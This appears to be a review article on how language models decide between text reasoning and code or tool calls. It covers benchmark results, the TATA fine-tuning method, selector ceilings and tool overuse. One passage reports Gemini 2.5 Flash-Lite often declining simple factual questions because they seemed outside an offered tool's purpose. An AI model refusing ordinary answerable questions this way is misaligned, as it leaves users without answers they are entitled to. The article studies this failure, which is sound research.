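On multiplication, GPT-4o answered 23% of the problems in text and got more than two-thirds of those wrong, while every program it ran gave the right answer. It used text for small numbers and code for very large ones, and made its mistakes on numbers in between. On date problems, it used code too often. Its answers were right 67% of the time with code and 88% in text.

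Smaller models sometimes did better because they used code more readily. In Game 24, the model has to combine a few whole numbers to make 24. GPT-4o always answered in text and scored 18%, while GPT-4o mini scored 62% and GPT-3.5 scored 92%. Chen and colleagues call this inverse scaling and attribute it to the larger model's overconfidence in its text reasoning. GPT-3.5 also beat GPT-4o on multiplication, but GPT-4o scored higher on the other 12 tasks.

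### Why code can lose on a task it could solve

Scores on Game 24 also depend heavily on the kind of program the model writes. GPT-4o scored 5% when told "Use code to answer the following question" and 88% with a long general prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building agents. It wrote code every time with both prompts. Adding the short instruction to Code Interpreter lowered GPT-3.5's score from 92% to 6%, again with code every time. A good program for this task searches through the possible combinations. With the short instruction, the models tended to write code that resembled reasoning in text, calculating and checking particular values without a proper search.

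Other programs are hard to write. In BoxLift, a task where the model assigns lifters of different strengths to a list of boxes, GPT-4o scored 57% in text and 30% with code. One of its programs never stopped running.

The date questions need little programming, but code still did worse than text. In one, Jane quit her job on March 20, 2020, 176 days have passed, and the model must find the date one year before today. The answer is September 12, 2019, but GPT-4o's program left out the 176 days. Chen and colleagues suggest that the code format restricts a model's reasoning. A model could make the same formalization error in text, but the gap between 88% for text and 64% for code suggests that such errors were more common in code.

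### Three steering methods and their cost

Chen and colleagues tried three ways to improve the choice between text and code. The first is a prompt telling Code Interpreter to use code. In the second, the model answers once in text and once in code, then receives both answers, along with the program's output, and combines them. In the third, the model rates its confidence in each method from 0 to 10 and uses the one with the higher rating.

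Each score below is the average, over tasks and models, of a method's success rate divided by the best rate any method achieved on the same task with the same model.

| Method | Score | Tokens per problem | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 73.9 | 1,016 | 11.7 |
| Code only | 77.2 | 683 | 10.3 |
| Code Interpreter, told to use code (GPT models only) | 74.5 | 1,422 | 24.3 |
| Both answers, then combined | 79.5 | 3,680 | 17.4 |
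| Confidence ratings | 69.4 | 1,408 | 10.0 |

Combining both answers scored highest, 2.3 points above code alone, but used more than five times as many tokens. Showing the model its program's output and letting it revise once used fewer tokens, 1,275, and scored an average of 78.6. That average appears to cover only the three GPT models, for which combining both answers scored 79.0.

Confidence ratings worked for choosing between text and code with GPT-4o, but not with weaker models. GPT-4o mini got every multiplication right when told to use code, but when it rated its own confidence, it answered about two-thirds of the problems in text and scored 42%.

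### TATA: training a model to choose

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude*, built the choice into fine-tuning. Their method, TATA, has four steps:

1. Start with text solutions to the GSM8K and MATH training problems. GPT-4o rewrites each solution so that Python does the calculations but the logic stays the same.
2. Group the problems in each dataset into 100 clusters by meaning, and take the problem at the center of each cluster as a test problem.
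3. Put one training problem and its text solution in the prompt as an example, and measure how many of the 100 test problems the base model then solves. Repeat with the code solution.
4. Choose the format or formats for each training problem by comparing the two scores, then fine-tune the model on the resulting mixture.

The comparison in step 4 uses the difference

d = (accuracy after the text example) − (accuracy after the code example)

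This measures which solution is the better example for the base model, not which format the model needs to solve that training problem. Xu and colleagues use it instead of fine-tuning the model on each solution and measuring the effect, which would take more compute.

Some problems have both text and code solutions. Every GSM8K problem keeps its text solution, and those with the lowest d also get a code solution. Every MATH problem keeps its code solution, and those with the highest d also get a text solution. At test time, the model receives the same prompt for every problem and picks a format itself.

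The table compares TATA with training on text alone and with training on code alone. The datasets outside the training domain are two sets of simple word problems, a set of college problems and OlympiadBench.

| Model and training | GSM8K and MATH (%) | Other four datasets (%) | All six (%) | Tokens | Code runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, text | 65.6 | 54.2 | 58.0 | 386 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, code | 69.0 | 54.5 | 59.3 | 393 | 2.66 |
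| Llama 3 8B, TATA | 69.6 | 57.6 | 61.5 | 372 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, text | 76.2 | 63.1 | 67.5 | 380 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code | 81.2 | 66.8 | 71.6 | 418 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TATA | 81.4 | 66.9 | 71.7 | 394 | 1.26 |

Across the five models with a full cost comparison, TATA was 2 to 4 points more accurate than text training and 0.1 to 2.4 points more accurate than code training. It ran code at most about half as often as code training did. For Llama, TATA's advantage over code training was larger outside the training domain (3.1 points) than inside it (0.6 points), but Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained almost nothing in either case.

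Most of Llama's gain probably came from using mostly text for school problems and mostly code for competition problems, rather than from matching the format to each problem. After TATA training, it ran code an average of 0.12 times per school problem (GSM8K) and 2.33 times per competition problem (MATH). When Xu and colleagues kept the same proportions of text and code within each dataset but assigned the extra solutions at random, Llama scored 61.0%, only half a point below its score with TATA.

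The proportions did matter. Training on both solutions to every problem gave 58.2%, and the model then ran code an average of only 0.51 times per MATH problem, even though training on code had beaten training on text by 10 points on MATH. Nguyen and colleagues had found that giving every problem both formats preserves coverage, but doing so doesn't teach a model which format to prefer.

### Judges, fallbacks and fixed prompts

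Xu and colleagues also describe three earlier ways to choose. A second model can judge between finished text and code answers. A model can use code by default and fall back to text if the program crashes or runs out of time, as in MAmmoTH. The user can also choose in advance with a fixed prompt, as in Qwen2.5-Math. They tested the judge and the fallback, along with a version of their own training in which GPT-4o picked the format for each problem.

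| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 66.2 | 58.0 | 67.5 |
| Code only | 67.8 | 59.3 | 71.6 |
| Code, with fallback to text | 67.8 | 59.4 | 71.5 |
| Judge | 66.1 | 57.3 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o picks the training formats | 64.7 | 56.3 | 65.9 |
| TATA | 68.5 | 61.5 | 71.7 |

The fallback made almost no difference. It can help only when a program visibly fails, and most of the faulty programs in Tong and colleagues' experiment did not visibly fail. The models here could also read error messages and try again, which left even fewer failures for the fallback to handle.

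The judge did worse than code alone on all three models, although it had both answers to choose from. Xu and colleagues used the base model itself as the judge, and a stronger one might do better. But a stronger model didn't help in training, where GPT-4o's choices between text and code gave lower accuracy than using text for everything. This supports Xu and colleagues' view that the right mixture depends on the model being trained.

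### Python as a calculator or as the main algorithm

A model that chooses code still has to decide how to use it. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two patterns in *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When*. In the calculator pattern, the model reasons in text and uses Python for arithmetic or checking. In the algorithmic pattern, it turns the whole problem into a program. They argue that many failures come from using the wrong pattern.

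One example is 1000! ÷ (800! × 2!). A program that computed the factorials directly and divided them with `/` failed because the result was too large for Python's floating-point numbers. Canceling 800! by hand and multiplying the remaining factors worked. The direct method would also have worked if the program had divided with `//`, which gives an exact whole-number result here, and had used 2! instead of the 100! it contained by mistake.

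In the other example, the task is to find the first 10-digit prime in the decimal expansion of π. One solution checked blocks of digits in separate tool calls until it ran out of context, while a program that scanned the digits found 5926535897, which begins at the fourth decimal place. The failed solution seems to have skipped this number by moving ten digits at a time. If it had moved one digit at a time, it would have found the prime on the fourth check. In both examples, a specific mistake explains the failure at least as well as the choice of pattern does.

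To train a model to choose between text and code, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solve each training problem both ways and select the more suitable method. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on both solutions, then used DPO to make it more likely to use the selected method.

| After each stage | MATH500: contains code (%) | MATH500: code and correct answer (%) | AIME 2024: contains code (%) | AIME 2024: code and correct answer (%) |
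|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 64.0 | 58.2 | 26.7 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO | 70.5 | 63.2 | 50.0 | 26.7 |

The share of AIME solutions that contain code rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, which the paper mistakenly describes as a gain in accuracy. The number of problems solved correctly with code rose from two to eight out of 30. On MATH500, about 90% of the solutions with code were correct both before and after DPO, so DPO made the model use code more often without making that code more reliable. The table leaves out correct answers given without code, so the change in overall accuracy is unknown.

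### The ceiling on selection

Suppose text solves 70 of 100 problems, code solves 75, and 60 problems are in both groups. Text alone then solves 10 and code alone solves 15, so a perfect selector would solve 60 + 10 + 15 = 85. The choice matters only for the 25 problems that exactly one method solves. If a selector is right on a fraction q of those, it solves

60 + 25q

problems. Always using code solves 15 of the 25, which is q = 0.6, so a selector has to be right more than 60% of the time on these problems to be worth having. Tossing a coin would solve 72.5 on average, and a selector with q = 0.8 would solve 80.

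How many problems a perfect selector can solve depends on how many text and code both solve. If code solved everything that text did, the selector would solve only the 75 that code solves. Lin and Xu's tool model came close to this on Omni-MATH, where perfect selection would have added less than 2 points to its score after 256 attempts per problem.

Measuring the ceiling from one attempt per method can also exaggerate it. Suppose that on 40 of the 100 problems, each method succeeds half the time at random. On average, both methods solve 10 of these, only text solves 10, only code solves 10, and neither solves 10. If both methods always solve another 50, only code solves 5, and neither solves the last 5, then text again solves 70 in total, code solves 75, and both solve 60. But no selector can predict which attempts will succeed on the 40 random problems, so even the best one would solve 75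 on average, the same as always using code.

A judge that reads finished answers can avoid this limit by checking them, but it has to recognize which one is right. On a logic task in Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored 86% in text and 79% with code, but only 77% after combining its answers. On Game 24, combining gave 33%, more than the 28% that text and code could have solved between them. The combining step also lets the model write a new answer instead of selecting one.

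### Unnecessary tool calls in 2026

To choose in advance, a model must estimate whether it will succeed without a tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested this with tasks at three levels of difficulty, such as arithmetic from 20 + 20 to trillion-scale multiplication. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools sparingly also reduced calls on hard tasks, and average accuracy across six models fell by 8.4 points.

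The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would fail without a tool, using the model's internal activations before it starts to answer. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier scored the first one higher 89% to 96% of the time. Starting the model's answer with a sentence based on this prediction, such as "I need to use a tool for this question," reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points.

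Sun and colleagues conclude that models know when they need tools but don't act on it. However, the classifier could partly be recognizing types of task, since some types, such as looking up an invented event, always need a tool. It also predicts only whether the model fails without the tool, while a good selector has to predict whether the tool would succeed.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, gave models Python on GSM8K. They counted a problem as easy for a model if it solved the problem at least half the time without Python, and as hard otherwise. Six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 0.53 Python calls on easy problems and 0.58 on hard ones, so they hardly adjusted their tool use to their own ability. With Python, average accuracy fell from 93% to 86% on easy problems and rose from 16% to 46% on hard ones.

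Both changes in accuracy are doubtful. The researchers used the same text scores to divide the problems and to measure the change, so chance variation exaggerates the loss in one group and the gain in the other. Combining the groups avoids this, and GPT-5.2 still falls from 95.3% to 91.5% with tools. But the same calculation gives Claude Haiku 4.5 only 36% without tools, whereas Kutakh measured about 98% for the same model on GSM8K questions. The prompts or the grading must have caused many correct answers to be marked wrong, which may also explain some of the apparent harm from tools.

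The paper also gives a rule for when a call is worthwhile:

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ / R) × (extra cost of the tool)

where R is the value of a correct answer and λ is the weight given to cost. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a call costs 0.05, the call has to raise the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Training that rewards only correct answers sets λ to zero, so even a tiny improvement justifies a call. *AdaTIR* (2026) makes the same criticism and adjusts the training for difficulty.

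When Zeng and colleagues subtracted 0.05 per tool call from the reward for correct answers, average calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy changed by about a point or less. The smaller model also became more selective, making 0.3 calls per GSM8K problem and about 2.4 per AIME problem.

A tool can affect answers even when the model doesn't call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple, mostly factual questions and offered a related tool that couldn't answer them. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It often declined to answer because the question was outside the tool's purpose. Indefinite integrals, offered with a tool for definite integrals,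 were among the worst affected. Grok 4.1 Fast didn't have this problem. A general Python interpreter may cause fewer of these failures because it has no narrow purpose.

A model that calls tools more often can still write shorter responses. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2.7 had the same score on AIME 2025 and differed by at most a point on two other competition sets. gpt-oss-120b called Python on 99.7% of problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4%, but gpt-oss-120b's responses were shorter, at 21,600 tokens against 27,400. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary models running code usually finished sooner than reasoning models working in text.
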